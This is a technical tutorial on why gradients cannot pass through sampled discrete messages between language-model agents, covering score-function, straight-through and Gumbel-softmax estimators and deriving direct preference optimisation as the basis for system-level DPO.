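# Training several language models together on one preference loss when their messages are discrete

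## Why a sampled message stops the gradient

Many AI systems consist of several models that work on one task and pass text to one another. For example, one language model drafts an answer and a second revises it, or a language model writes a caption and an image generator draws the picture. Researchers call this a compound AI system or, when the parts are mostly language models, a multi-agent system. An agent is one of the language models in the system, or one role if a single model plays several. A message is text that one agent produces for another to read, and the final output is what the system returns to the user.

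Engineers improve a neural network by measuring the error at its output and using calculus to trace that error back to every adjustable number inside. This procedure fails between two agents because the first passes words to the second, and a word, unlike a number inside a network, cannot change by a small amount. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) contrasts a single network, which is differentiable throughout, with compound systems, which contain non-differentiable components and so need other methods. Yu, Liu and colleagues write in *Learning to Communicate* (2026) that passing discrete messages creates "optimization boundaries between agents".

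*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) observed that neural networks with random parts rarely used categorical variables, which take one value from a fixed list, because nobody could send an error signal back through the samples. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to train all the parts of a multi-model system at once from people's preferences, and its method has to get around the same obstacle. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, is a loss that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs.

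### Probabilities, samples and gradients

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network first computes a real number for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{u_v}}{\sum_w e^{u_w}}$$

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become the probabilities 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

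To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This is sampling. The program could instead take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding), but Jurafsky and Martin note that the result tends to be generic and repetitive. The probability of a whole text $y$ given an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is therefore a sum:

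$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$.

Training uses a loss $L$, a number that is low when the model does well. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each of the network's parameters $\theta$. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every parameter a small step against its derivative, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ sets the step size. Backpropagation, the usual way to compute the gradient, applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, multiplying the derivative of each operation by the derivatives of those that come after it. If one factor in such a product is zero, the whole product is zero.

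### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Nobody has a formula for much of what people value in an answer, so the loss has to come from comparisons. A person (or a model standing in for one) picks the better of two outputs for the same input. These form a preference pair, with a winner and a loser.

The usual account of such choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $s_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $s_i/(s_i+s_j)$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the form now common in machine learning by writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any real number, and then dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_i}$:

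$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If one answer scores a point more than the other, a judge prefers it about 73% of the time, whether the scores are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

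We fit scores to recorded choices by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which for a single pair is $-\log\sigma(r_{\text{winner}}-r_{\text{loser}})$. If the two scores differ by one point, the loss is 0.31 when the higher-scoring answer won and 1.31 when it lost. Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well. That seems about right, because a single score per answer cannot represent a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

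Preference training usually also involves a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The loss then depends on how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the copy, which keeps the model from drifting far on little evidence. The standard measure is the log-ratio, which is the log of the probability the trained model gives a text minus the log of the probability the reference model gives it. Wang and colleagues point out that a reference model would be unnecessary with unlimited true preference data. Real datasets are never that complete, and in practice the reference matters. With several agents, each trainable agent has its own frozen copy.

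### Two agents and a hint

Now let Agent A send a one-token message, a hint $y$ that is either 0 or 1. A has one parameter, the logit $a$, and $P(y=1)=\sigma(a)$. (With two tokens, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid.) At the start $a=0$, so the two hints are equally likely.

Agent B reads the hint and gives an answer $z$, again 0 or 1. B answers 1 with probability 0.8 after hint 1 and 0.4 after hint 0. B has a separate logit for each case, $b_1=\ln 4\approx 1.39$ and $b_0=\ln(2/3)\approx -0.41$. People who compare the two possible final outputs prefer $z=1$.

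| Hint $y$ | Answer $z$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |

The probability of the preferred answer is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.6. Hint 1 is more useful to this Agent B, so training should increase $a$.

### Where the derivative disappears

Suppose a programmer runs the system once, Agent A happens to draw hint 1, and B gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.8. Call that probability $f$. Backpropagation would compute the effect of $a$ on $f$ as a product along the path from one to the other:

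$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e}\cdot\frac{\partial e}{\partial y}\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial p}\cdot\frac{\partial p}{\partial a}$$

The last factor is the derivative of the probability $p=\sigma(a)$ with respect to the logit $a$. The sigmoid is smooth, and its derivative at $a=0$ is $p(1-p)=0.25$. The first factor is not a problem either, because agent B turns each incoming token into an embedding $e$, a vector that represents the token inside the network, and everything B does with $e$ is differentiable.

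The gradient stops at the sampling step because the sampled token jumps between values instead of changing smoothly with the probability. One way to sample the hint is to pick a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and output 1 if $u$ is greater than $1-\sigma(a)$, and 0 otherwise. If $u=0.7$, then at $a=0$ the threshold is 0.5 and the hint is 1. Raising $a$ to 0.1 lowers the threshold to 0.475, but the hint is still 1. For this $u$, the hint is 1 for every $a$ above about −0.85 and 0 for every $a$ below it. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist.

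The embedding lookup that follows does not restore the gradient. Agent B uses the token as an index into a table of embeddings, which has rows for token 0 and token 1 but nothing in between. The lookup can be written as multiplication by a vector with a single 1 in it, which is a linear operation, but that vector still jumps as $a$ changes. *Drifting Objectives for Refining Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same problem in a related setting, where the softmax is differentiable and the embedding step is linear, but the hard selection of a token between them blocks the gradient.

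And yet the quantity that matters does depend smoothly on $a$. Averaging over both hints gives

$$P(z=1) = 0.8\,\sigma(a) + 0.4\,(1-\sigma(a)) = 0.4 + 0.4\,\sigma(a)$$

At $a=0$ this is 0.6, and its derivative is $0.4\times 0.25 = 0.1$. Backpropagation through the sampled hint incorrectly returns 0.

The slope of 0.1 comes from the few draws for which a change in $a$ flips the hint. When $a$ rises from 0 to 0.1, the hint flips from 0 to 1 only for values of $u$ between 0.475 and 0.5, about 2.5% of all draws. Each flip raises B's probability of the preferred answer from 0.4 to 0.8, so the average rises by 0.025 × 0.4 = 0.01, which matches a slope of 0.1 over a step of 0.1. With a smaller step, flips are rarer but each still adds 0.4. A derivative taken at one fixed draw misses them all. *Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) gives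 the example of a coin that shows 1 with probability $p$. The derivative of the average is 1, but the derivative through the sampled coin is almost surely 0.

The objective has a gradient, but we cannot compute it by differentiating through the sampled hint. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general condition. One may replace the derivative of the average with the average of the derivatives only if, for each fixed random draw, the result varies continuously with the parameter. The hint violates that condition. In the paper's diagrams, a sampled quantity "blocks" the path from a parameter to the cost, though the expected cost can still have a derivative.

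Greedy decoding is worse than sampling because it makes the objective flat on either side of a jump. If Agent A always sends its more probable hint, the preferred answer has probability 0.4 for every negative $a$ and 0.8 for every positive one. Sampling breaks the gradient's path through the message, but its randomness also makes the average objective smooth. The same kind of jump appears outside machine learning. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (Quera-Bofarull, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated economy in which each worker joins whichever firm promises the highest utility, and it lists that choice among the parts of the model that cannot be differentiated.

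In practice, a program that trains only by backpropagation will keep improving Agent B and leave Agent A unchanged. In this toy case, B could compensate by learning to answer 1 whatever the hint. A real second agent that sees only the message cannot compensate, because it cannot recover a fact that the first agent left out. The gradient still stops at the message even if the second model is differentiable from end to end. *DTO* (2026), a paper on rewriting stories, considers training a text generator on the score that a second neural network gives its output. The scoring network is differentiable, but it takes tokens as input, so no gradient would reach the generator.

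The sum above is easy to compute and differentiate when there are only two possible hints, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{250}$ possible 50-token messages, too many to sum over. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate the derivative from samples or to replace the discrete choice of tokens with a smooth approximation.

### Why training on existing text avoids the problem

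Ordinary language model training avoids this problem because it uses existing text instead of sampling from the model. At each position, the program reads off the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, then supplies that token as context for the next position, regardless of what the model would have chosen. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. Because the tokens are constants, the loss is a smooth function of the logits.

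*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that, for a fixed token $y$, the derivative of $\log p_y$ with respect to the logit of token $v$ is $1-p_v$ if $v = y$ and $-p_v$ otherwise. In the textbook example, if the word that follows "So long and thanks for" is "all", the derivatives for the four logits are 0.56, −0.33, −0.15 and −0.08. Training raises the logit of "all" and lowers the other three, lowering the most probable ones most.

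The same holds for Agent A once a hint is recorded. If the recorded hint is 1, its log-probability $\log\sigma(a)$ has derivative $1-0.5=0.5$ at $a=0$, even if A itself drew the hint at random. The probability of a fixed message is differentiable, but a recorded hint doesn't include any information about whether it was a good one.

### Judging a message by its result

That gap would remain even if tokens were differentiable. Users of a compound system normally see only the final output, so they can state preferences only about that, as Wang and colleagues observe. Nobody has compared one message with another, and it is unclear whether anyone could, since a message's worth depends on what the next agent does with it.

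The hint example makes this concrete. For any Agent B, the derivative that Agent A needs is

$$\frac{\partial P(z=1)}{\partial a} = \sigma(a)\,(1-\sigma(a))\,\big[P(z=1\mid y=1)-P(z=1\mid y=0)\big]$$

If we swap B's two probabilities, so that B does better after hint 0, the derivative changes from 0.1 to −0.1. A should now be updated in the opposite direction, even though A itself has not changed. If B answers 1 with probability 0.6 whichever hint it reads, the derivative is 0 and A should not be updated.

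Judging each hint by the single answer that followed it is also unreliable, even with two agents and one token. In the table above, a third of the preferred answers (0.20 out of 0.60) come after the worse hint, and a quarter of the dispreferred ones (0.10 out of 0.40) come after the better hint.

Training each agent separately needs no gradient through the messages, but it can fail even if each agent becomes good at its own job. To illustrate this, Wang and colleagues twice asked GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to "Generate three separate images of a cat being progressively angrier". Each time, GPT-4 wrote three captions, and the image generator DALL·E drew a picture from each. The first set of captions described realistic images of a calm cat, a slightly irritated one and a very angry one. The second set described cartoons of a slightly annoyed cat, an angry one and a furious one. Both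 sets described increasingly angry cats, and Wang and colleagues judged that DALL·E followed each caption accurately, but only the second set of pictures showed a clear progression.

They attribute the failure to GPT-4's inconsistent collaboration with DALL·E. The problem could equally be that the image generator drew the realistic cats too much alike in temper, and one pair of requests, judged by eye, is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Both sets of captions also describe three different cats, with different fur and backgrounds, which probably made the results worse. But on the first request, each model did its own part acceptably and the user still did not get the pictures they asked for.

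In one test that paired Llama-3-8B, a language model already tuned to follow instructions, with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL on similar tasks, only 32% of the image sequences came out in the right order. Three images in random order would be right about 17% of the time.

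## Earlier ways to train through discrete messages

Between 1992 and 2022, researchers developed two ways to estimate a gradient through a random discrete choice. One keeps the choice discrete and estimates the gradient from many sampled runs and their rewards. The other, continuous relaxation, replaces the choice with a smooth mixture of the options so that a derivative exists. By 2017, researchers had tried both on pairs of small neural networks that send each other messages, and many of the problems they encountered also occur with language models.

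### The score-function estimator

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, considered a network of units that each pick an output at random. The network then receives a single reward, and each unit adjusts its parameters using only that reward and its own input and output. Williams named this family of rules REINFORCE. Many researchers now call the underlying gradient estimate the score-function estimator.

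The derivation takes two lines. In the hint example, let $p(y)$ be the probability that Agent A sends hint $y$, and $r(y)$ the average reward that follows it. The derivative of the expected reward $R$ is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y r(y)\,\frac{\partial p(y)}{\partial a}$$

This sum is not an average, because its terms no longer carry the probabilities of the hints as weights, so we can't estimate it by running the system many times and averaging. The identity $\partial p = p\,\partial \log p$ puts the weights back:

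$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_y p(y)\,r(y)\,\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial a} = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial a}\right]$$

A program can run the system, multiply the reward by the derivative of the log-probability of the hint Agent A sent, and average over runs. The formula contains no derivative of the reward or of anything Agent B does.

The derivative of the hint's log-probability, $\partial \log p(y)/\partial a$, is $y-\sigma(a)$. At $a=0$ this is 0.5 for hint 1 and −0.5 for hint 0. The reward is 1 when B gives the preferred answer and 0 otherwise. Hint 1 and the preferred answer occur together with probability 0.40, and hint 0 and the preferred answer with probability 0.20, so the average of the reward times the derivative is 0.40 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.1. This is the true derivative of the expected reward, whereas backpropagation through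 the sampled hint gave 0. A third of the preferred answers follow the worse hint and push $a$ in the wrong direction, but the other two thirds outweigh them.

### Noise and baselines

A single run gives 0.5, −0.5 or 0, which is a poor estimate of a slope of 0.1. The standard deviation of one run is 0.37, so it takes about 1,400 runs to reduce the standard error to 0.01.

The usual remedy is to subtract a constant $b$, the baseline, from the reward. The average of $y-\sigma(a)$ is zero, so subtracting $b$ leaves the average of the estimate unchanged and affects only its noise. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013), in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, derived the constant that gives the least variance for a binary unit:

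$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\sigma(a))^2 R\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\sigma(a))^2\right]}$$

In the example, the squared factor is 0.25 for either hint, so $b^*$ is the average reward, 0.6. With this baseline the standard deviation falls to 0.22, and 500 runs give as precise an estimate as 1,400 runs without it. Williams had no theory for choosing a baseline but found in experiments that an adaptive one, such as a running average of past rewards, could greatly speed up learning.

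Baselines help less with long messages, because the same reward multiplies the derivative of every token's log-probability, including tokens that made no difference. Jang and colleagues state that the variance of the gradient estimate grows linearly with the number of dimensions of the sample. Williams found REINFORCE "especially slow" when a single reward came at the end of a long episode, since it works by "spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times". Williams also warned that even with one unit and two possible actions, the rule has some chance of settling permanently on the worse action, although its average step is always towards the better one.

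### Fresh samples and a reward

The formula averages over hints that A sends with its current parameters. Suppose a programmer records many runs at $a=0$ and keeps using them until $a$ has risen to 2, where A sends hint 1 with probability 0.88. The recorded runs then give 0.40 × 0.12 − 0.20 × 0.88, or about −0.13, when the true derivative is 0.04, so training would push $a$ back down. A baseline of 0.6 corrects the sign, but the estimate is then 0.10, more than twice the true value. Multiplying each recorded run by the ratio of the hint's new probability to its old one corrects for the difference exactly. But for a long message, that ratio is a product of one factor per token, and it quickly becomes extremely large or close to zero.

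Gu, Im and Li (2017), in *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding*, wrote ordinary training and REINFORCE as one formula, the average of $R(Y)\,\nabla\log p(Y\mid X)$ over texts $Y$. Ordinary training takes the texts from a fixed dataset and sets $R$ to 1, while REINFORCE samples them from the model itself and needs an $R$ that is higher for better texts. A preference pair doesn't include values of $R$, so using preferences this way requires first converting them into scores.

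### Which derivatives exist in a chain of agents

In 2015 Schulman and colleagues gave a general rule for computing gradients in systems that mix random draws with ordinary functions. They represent the system as a stochastic computation graph, which has one node for each draw and each function. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to a parameter has two kinds of term. If the parameter affects a random draw through differentiable functions alone, that draw contributes a score-function term, which is the derivative of its log-probability times the sum of all losses downstream of it. If the parameter affects a loss in the same way, that loss contributes an ordinary derivative.

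Take an input $x$, a message $y$ from Agent A, a final output $z$ from Agent B and a reward $R$ for $z$. With parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the rule gives

$$\nabla_{\theta_A}\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla\log p_A(y\mid x)\right],\qquad \nabla_{\theta_B}\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\left[R\,\nabla\log p_B(z\mid x,y)\right]$$

The gradient for A exists as long as the probability of each message varies smoothly with A's parameters, which a softmax guarantees. This is true even if B is discontinuous or is a program that nobody can inspect. Backpropagation needs a differentiable path from the parameters to the loss, and one agent can have such a path when the other doesn't. For example, if the loss is the negative log-probability that B assigns to a known correct answer, backpropagation trains B directly and only A needs the score-function term.

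Schulman and colleagues also showed how to get these estimates from standard software. The programmer multiplies the log-probability of each sampled text by the reward that followed, treating the reward as a constant, then adds up the products and differentiates the sum. Each sampled text can have its own baseline, which may depend on anything that text does not influence. A's baseline can therefore use the user's request, and B's can use the message as well.

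### The straight-through estimator

If B is a neural network, the score-function estimator wastes information, because B's own derivatives indicate how its answer would respond to a slightly different input. In an online lecture in 2012 Geoffrey Hinton suggested a shortcut: run the system with the hard 0 or 1, but in the backward pass pretend that the jump was the identity function. Bengio and colleagues named this the straight-through estimator. For the hint it gives

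$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} \approx f'(y)\cdot\sigma'(a)$$

where $f(y)$ is B's probability of the preferred answer. (The name is ambiguous. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) separates the crude rule that sets the derivative of the jump to 1 from the version above, which approximates the difference $f(1)-f(0)$ by a straight line. Bengio and colleagues got better results when they left out the factor $\sigma'(a)$.)

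To evaluate this, we have to specify how B's output depends on a hint between 0 and 1. Suppose B interpolates linearly between its two logits, so that $f(y)=\sigma(b_0+(b_1-b_0)y)$. The slope is then 0.43 at hint 0 and 0.29 at hint 1. Multiplying these by $\sigma'(0)=0.25$ gives estimates of 0.108 and 0.072, which average 0.090. This average is 10% below the true value of 0.1, but the estimate from a single run is far closer to 0.1 than a single score-function estimate is.

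The bias depends on what B does at inputs it never receives. Training on real hints determines B's output at 0 and 1 but does not constrain it in between. If the output curve fell just after 0 and again just before 1, both slopes would be negative, and the estimator would push A towards the worse hint. Bengio and colleagues say the estimate has the right sign for a single layer of units but may not with more layers, yet a curve like this can give even one unit the wrong sign. Williams had already noted in 1992 the underlying problem that, for a binary unit, the average slope at the sampled outputs need not have any particular relation to the desired derivative.

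Straight-through training often worked in practice. Bengio and colleagues used it to train a digit classifier in which binary units switched parts of the network on and off. It reached a test error of 1.39%, the lowest of the methods they tried. The score-function estimator reached 1.89% and needed a learning rate 100 times smaller for the switching units than for the rest of the network. But *MuProp* (2015) introduced an unbiased estimator that clearly beat straight-through on some tasks, and straight-through's bias still causes problems in recent work. In *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks* (2026), test accuracy stalled below about 93% with straight-through in the hidden layer and passed 98% with a different estimator there.

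### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

Jang and colleagues, and independently Chris Maddison and colleagues, published a more careful relaxation in 2016. It starts from an old way of sampling. For each token $v$, draw $u_v$ uniformly between 0 and 1, compute the noise $g_v=-\ln(-\ln u_v)$, and pick the token with the largest $\log p_v+g_v$. This picks each token with exactly its probability $p_v$, and the randomness now sits in noise that does not depend on the parameters. Picking the largest value is still a jump, so they replaced it with a softmax:

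$$\tilde y_v = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_v+g_v)/\tau\right)}{\sum_w \exp\left((\log p_w+g_w)/\tau\right)}$$

The result is a set of weights that add up to 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly they are spread. As $\tau$ approaches 0, one weight approaches 1 and the others approach 0, as with a real token. For large $\tau$, the weights are nearly equal.

With two tokens the formula reduces to $\tilde y=\sigma\big((a+\ln\frac{u}{1-u})/\tau\big)$. For the earlier draw $u=0.7$, the sampled hint was 1 and its derivative was 0. At $a=0$ and $\tau=1$, the relaxed hint is 0.7 and its derivative is 0.21. At $\tau=0.1$ the relaxed hint is 0.9998, almost a real token, but the derivative is only 0.002. A draw of $u=0.5$, right on the boundary, would have a derivative of 2.5 at the same temperature. So at low temperatures most draws have derivatives near zero and a few have large ones, which makes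 the estimate noisy. At high temperatures the noise is small, but B trains on hints that are very different from real ones. Jang and colleagues usually started with a high temperature and lowered it during training to a small value above zero.

If B has to receive real tokens, the straight-through version of Gumbel-softmax passes on the token with the largest weight and uses the derivative of the soft weights in the backward pass. This introduces a bias, because the program evaluates B's slope at the hard token and multiplies it by the slope of a soft one. The hint example shows the size of these effects, if B again mixes its two logits:

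| Estimator | Average estimate (true value 0.100) | Standard deviation of one run |
|---|---|---|
| Score function, no baseline | 0.100 | 0.37 |
| Score function, baseline 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.22 |
| Straight-through | 0.090 | 0.02 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau=1$ | 0.068 | 0.03 |
| Gumbel-softmax, $\tau=0.1$ | 0.099 | 0.25 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, $\tau=1$ | 0.060 | 0.03 |

Lowering the temperature removes the bias of plain Gumbel-softmax. The straight-through version reaches only 0.090, because B's slope at the hard tokens is the same at every temperature. The comparison puts the score function at a slight disadvantage, since it uses only B's sampled answer while the relaxed methods use B's exact probabilities and derivatives.

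Jang and colleagues tested the estimators on networks with discrete hidden units that predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With ten-way categorical units, the loss was 73.1 for the score function, 61.8 for straight-through, 59.7 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 59.0 for plain Gumbel-softmax. But a less noisy estimator did not always give a lower loss. On a second task, which used binary units to model whole digits, straight-through did worse than the score function (116.0 against 112.2).

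### Gradients between communicating networks

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) applied relaxation to messages between agents. Their agents were small recurrent networks that had to invent a code to solve puzzles together. During training, the sender's output $m$ was a real number and the receiver got $\sigma(m+\text{noise})$, so the gradient could flow back from receiver to sender. After training, the receiver got 1 if $m$ was positive and 0 otherwise. The noise was essential because it distorts values in the middle of the sigmoid much more than values at the ends, so the sender learns to use large positive and negative numbers, which survive the rounding.

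Foerster and colleagues compared this method, which they called DIAL, with agents that learned by trial and error which discrete message earned the most reward. In one puzzle, prisoners visit a room one at a time, can leave a light switch on or off, and must announce when all of them have been there. With three prisoners, both methods found the best strategy within 5,000 episodes, but DIAL found it sooner. With four, trial-and-error agents that did not share parameters did no better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL also solved a harder game in which each agent had to convey a handwritten digit in four one-bit messages, while the trial-and-error agents learned nothing.

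Foerster and colleagues explain the failure with a game in which the team wins or loses a point depending on the combination of the sender's bit, the receiver's bit and the receiver's action. Until the receiver uses the message, every message earns zero on average, so the sender can't learn from the rewards. The gradient from the receiver depends on what the receiver saw and did in that round, so wins and losses don't cancel. They also stopped the trial-and-error agents from training on stored experience, because data collected with an earlier version of the other agent becomes misleading. This is the same problem of stale samples, except that the partner is changing too.

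In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) gave the sender a vocabulary of 10,000 symbols and allowed up to 14 of them per message. The sender saw a photograph, and the receiver had to pick it out from 127 others. They compared REINFORCE with straight-through Gumbel-softmax. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates to converge. Agents trained with it also communicated less successfully, except when messages were a single symbol long, when they did better. Havrylov and Titov speculate that in this easy case, having unbiased gradient estimates mattered more than having low variance.

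They checked the bias by estimating the angle between the straight-through direction and the true gradient. After 400 updates the angle was below 90 degrees more than 99% of the time, so a small enough step would nearly always have reduced the loss. With plain Gumbel-softmax, the success rate dropped by up to 20% when a receiver trained on soft symbols was given discrete ones.

Those agents started from scratch and were free to invent their own language. The gap between the two estimators looked smaller in later experiments, which used networks that already handled human language. In *Cooperative Image Captioning*, Vered, Oren and colleagues (2019) pretrained a captioning network and a network that finds the image a caption describes, then trained the two together. At a matched level of caption quality, the right image was among the top ten of 5,000 candidates 80.5% of the time with REINFORCE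 and 80.6% with straight-through Gumbel-softmax, compared with 55.8% for an earlier system that kept the second network frozen. Among models with equal retrieval scores, REINFORCE produced clearly less natural captions (0.90 against 1.09 on a measure of similarity to human captions). The joint training needed a loss term to keep captions close to human ones, because otherwise the two networks drift into a code that only they understand. Vered and colleagues raised the retrieval score to 86.3% by passing the full word probabilities for a quarter of the training samples and sampled words for the rest.

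Relaxation also worked when the message was a transcript. Tjandra, Sakti and Nakamura (2018), in *End-to-End Feedback Loss in Speech Chain Framework via Straight-Through Estimator*, connected a speech recogniser to a speech synthesiser that reconstructed the original audio from the recognised text. Passing the reconstruction error back through the text lowered the recogniser's character error rate from 6.43% to 5.70%. Each text token was one of 32 characters, and in the best run the recogniser was given the correct preceding characters at each step.

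Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared five discretization methods in the same architecture and found that none was best in every test. Plain straight-through scored highest when five agents had to tell whether they had all received the same number, with 4.97 out of 5 against 4.59 to 4.76 for the others. When the researchers flipped random bits in the messages, straight-through scored 5.1 out of 10 and every other method scored about 9.9. The researchers suspect that the noise in the other four methods led the agents to learn codes that tolerate errors.

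### Why relaxation suits pretrained language models badly

A model that reads a relaxed token takes a weighted average of embeddings instead of looking up one. Agents that learn a code from scratch can learn to use these averages. But a pretrained model was trained only on real tokens, so a vector that is 60% "hot" and 40% "cold" may not represent "lukewarm" or any other usable meaning. With a vocabulary of 100,000, some of the weight can also spread over thousands of unrelated words.

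The error compounds over a long message because the writer reads its own earlier soft tokens as it produces new ones. Gu and colleagues found that mixing errors in translation models built up from word to word and spoiled later words even at a low temperature, especially when the model was pretrained. They switched to the straight-through version, which keeps the text real. However, its gradient estimates the effect of every alternative word by extending a straight line from the embedding of the word A chose. That estimate was only 10% off for a hint with two values and a gently curved B, but there is much less reason to trust it when B is a deep network reading a page of text.

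This approach also has practical problems. The weights are assigned to tokens in A's vocabulary, so B can use them only if it splits text into the same tokens, and models from different developers usually don't. If A divides its weight between "un" and "in" as the start of a word, and B has single tokens for "unhappy" and "indirect", no average of B's embeddings corresponds to A's mixture. Relaxed messages also take a lot of memory. A message of 500 tokens over a vocabulary of 100,000 is 50 million numbers, or about 100 megabytes at two bytes each, and the program must also keep both models' intermediate results until the gradient has passed back through B and every step of A's writing. The method can't be used if B is available only through a company's interface, which returns text and no gradients.

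Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT in 2022, is a score-function method. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers, to preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation adjusts the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens according to how far the reward is above or below a baseline. The algorithm also limits how far each round of updates can move those probabilities, so developers can reuse a batch of answers for a few steps before generating new ones. The same method can train several agents, but every round then needs new text from all of them, and the algorithm has to adjust the probabilities of all their tokens using a single score.

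## How a factorised likelihood makes the preference loss differentiable

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler way to learn from preferences that needs neither a reward model nor newly generated text. It trains a single language model on a fixed set of preference pairs with ordinary gradient descent. Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to systems of several models by changing only the probability that goes into the loss, so the original loss explains most of how the extension works.

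### Direct preference optimisation with one model

Suppose one model reads a request $x$ and writes an answer $z$, with no messages in between, and let $r(x,z)$ be the answer's score in the Bradley–Terry model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for a model $p$ that earns a high average score but stays close to the reference model $\bar p$:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\left[r(x,z)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\bar p)$$

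The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average log-ratio over answers sampled from the trained model. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. $\beta$ sets how strongly the trained model is penalised for moving away from the reference model.

Rafailov and colleagues note that this objective is not differentiable, for the same reason as with a sampled hint. But there is a formula for the best model. Putting both terms of the objective under one average gives

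$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{\bar p(z\mid x)\,e^{r(x,z)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1 over all possible answers. Dividing it by its sum, $N(x)=\sum_z \bar p(z\mid x)\,e^{r(x,z)/\beta}$, makes it one:

$$p^*(z\mid x)=\frac{1}{N(x)}\,\bar p(z\mid x)\,e^{r(x,z)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)+\beta\log N(x)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the divergence is smallest when $p=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best model. For example, if the only two possible answers have scores 1 and 0 and the reference model gives them equal probability, the best model gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.73 when $\beta=1$, 0.88 when $\beta=0.5$ and 0.99995 when $\beta=0.1$.

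Nobody can compute $p^*$ this way for real text, because the normaliser $N(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,z)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(z\mid x)}{\bar p(z\mid x)}+\beta\log N(x)$$

The score of an answer is $\beta$ times its log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the request. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same request, so the normaliser cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a judge's choice that contains nothing except the probabilities from two language models. Replacing $p^*$ with the model in training and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices gives the DPO loss:

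$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(z^w\mid x)}{\bar p(z^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(z^l\mid x)}{\bar p(z^l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $z^w$ is the winner and $z^l$ the loser. Writing the reward as a log-ratio might seem to restrict which preferences the model can represent. Rafailov and colleagues proved that it doesn't, as long as the reference model gives every answer some probability. Adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a request changes neither the judge's choices nor the best model, and among all the reward functions that differ only in this way, exactly one is a log-ratio times $\beta$.

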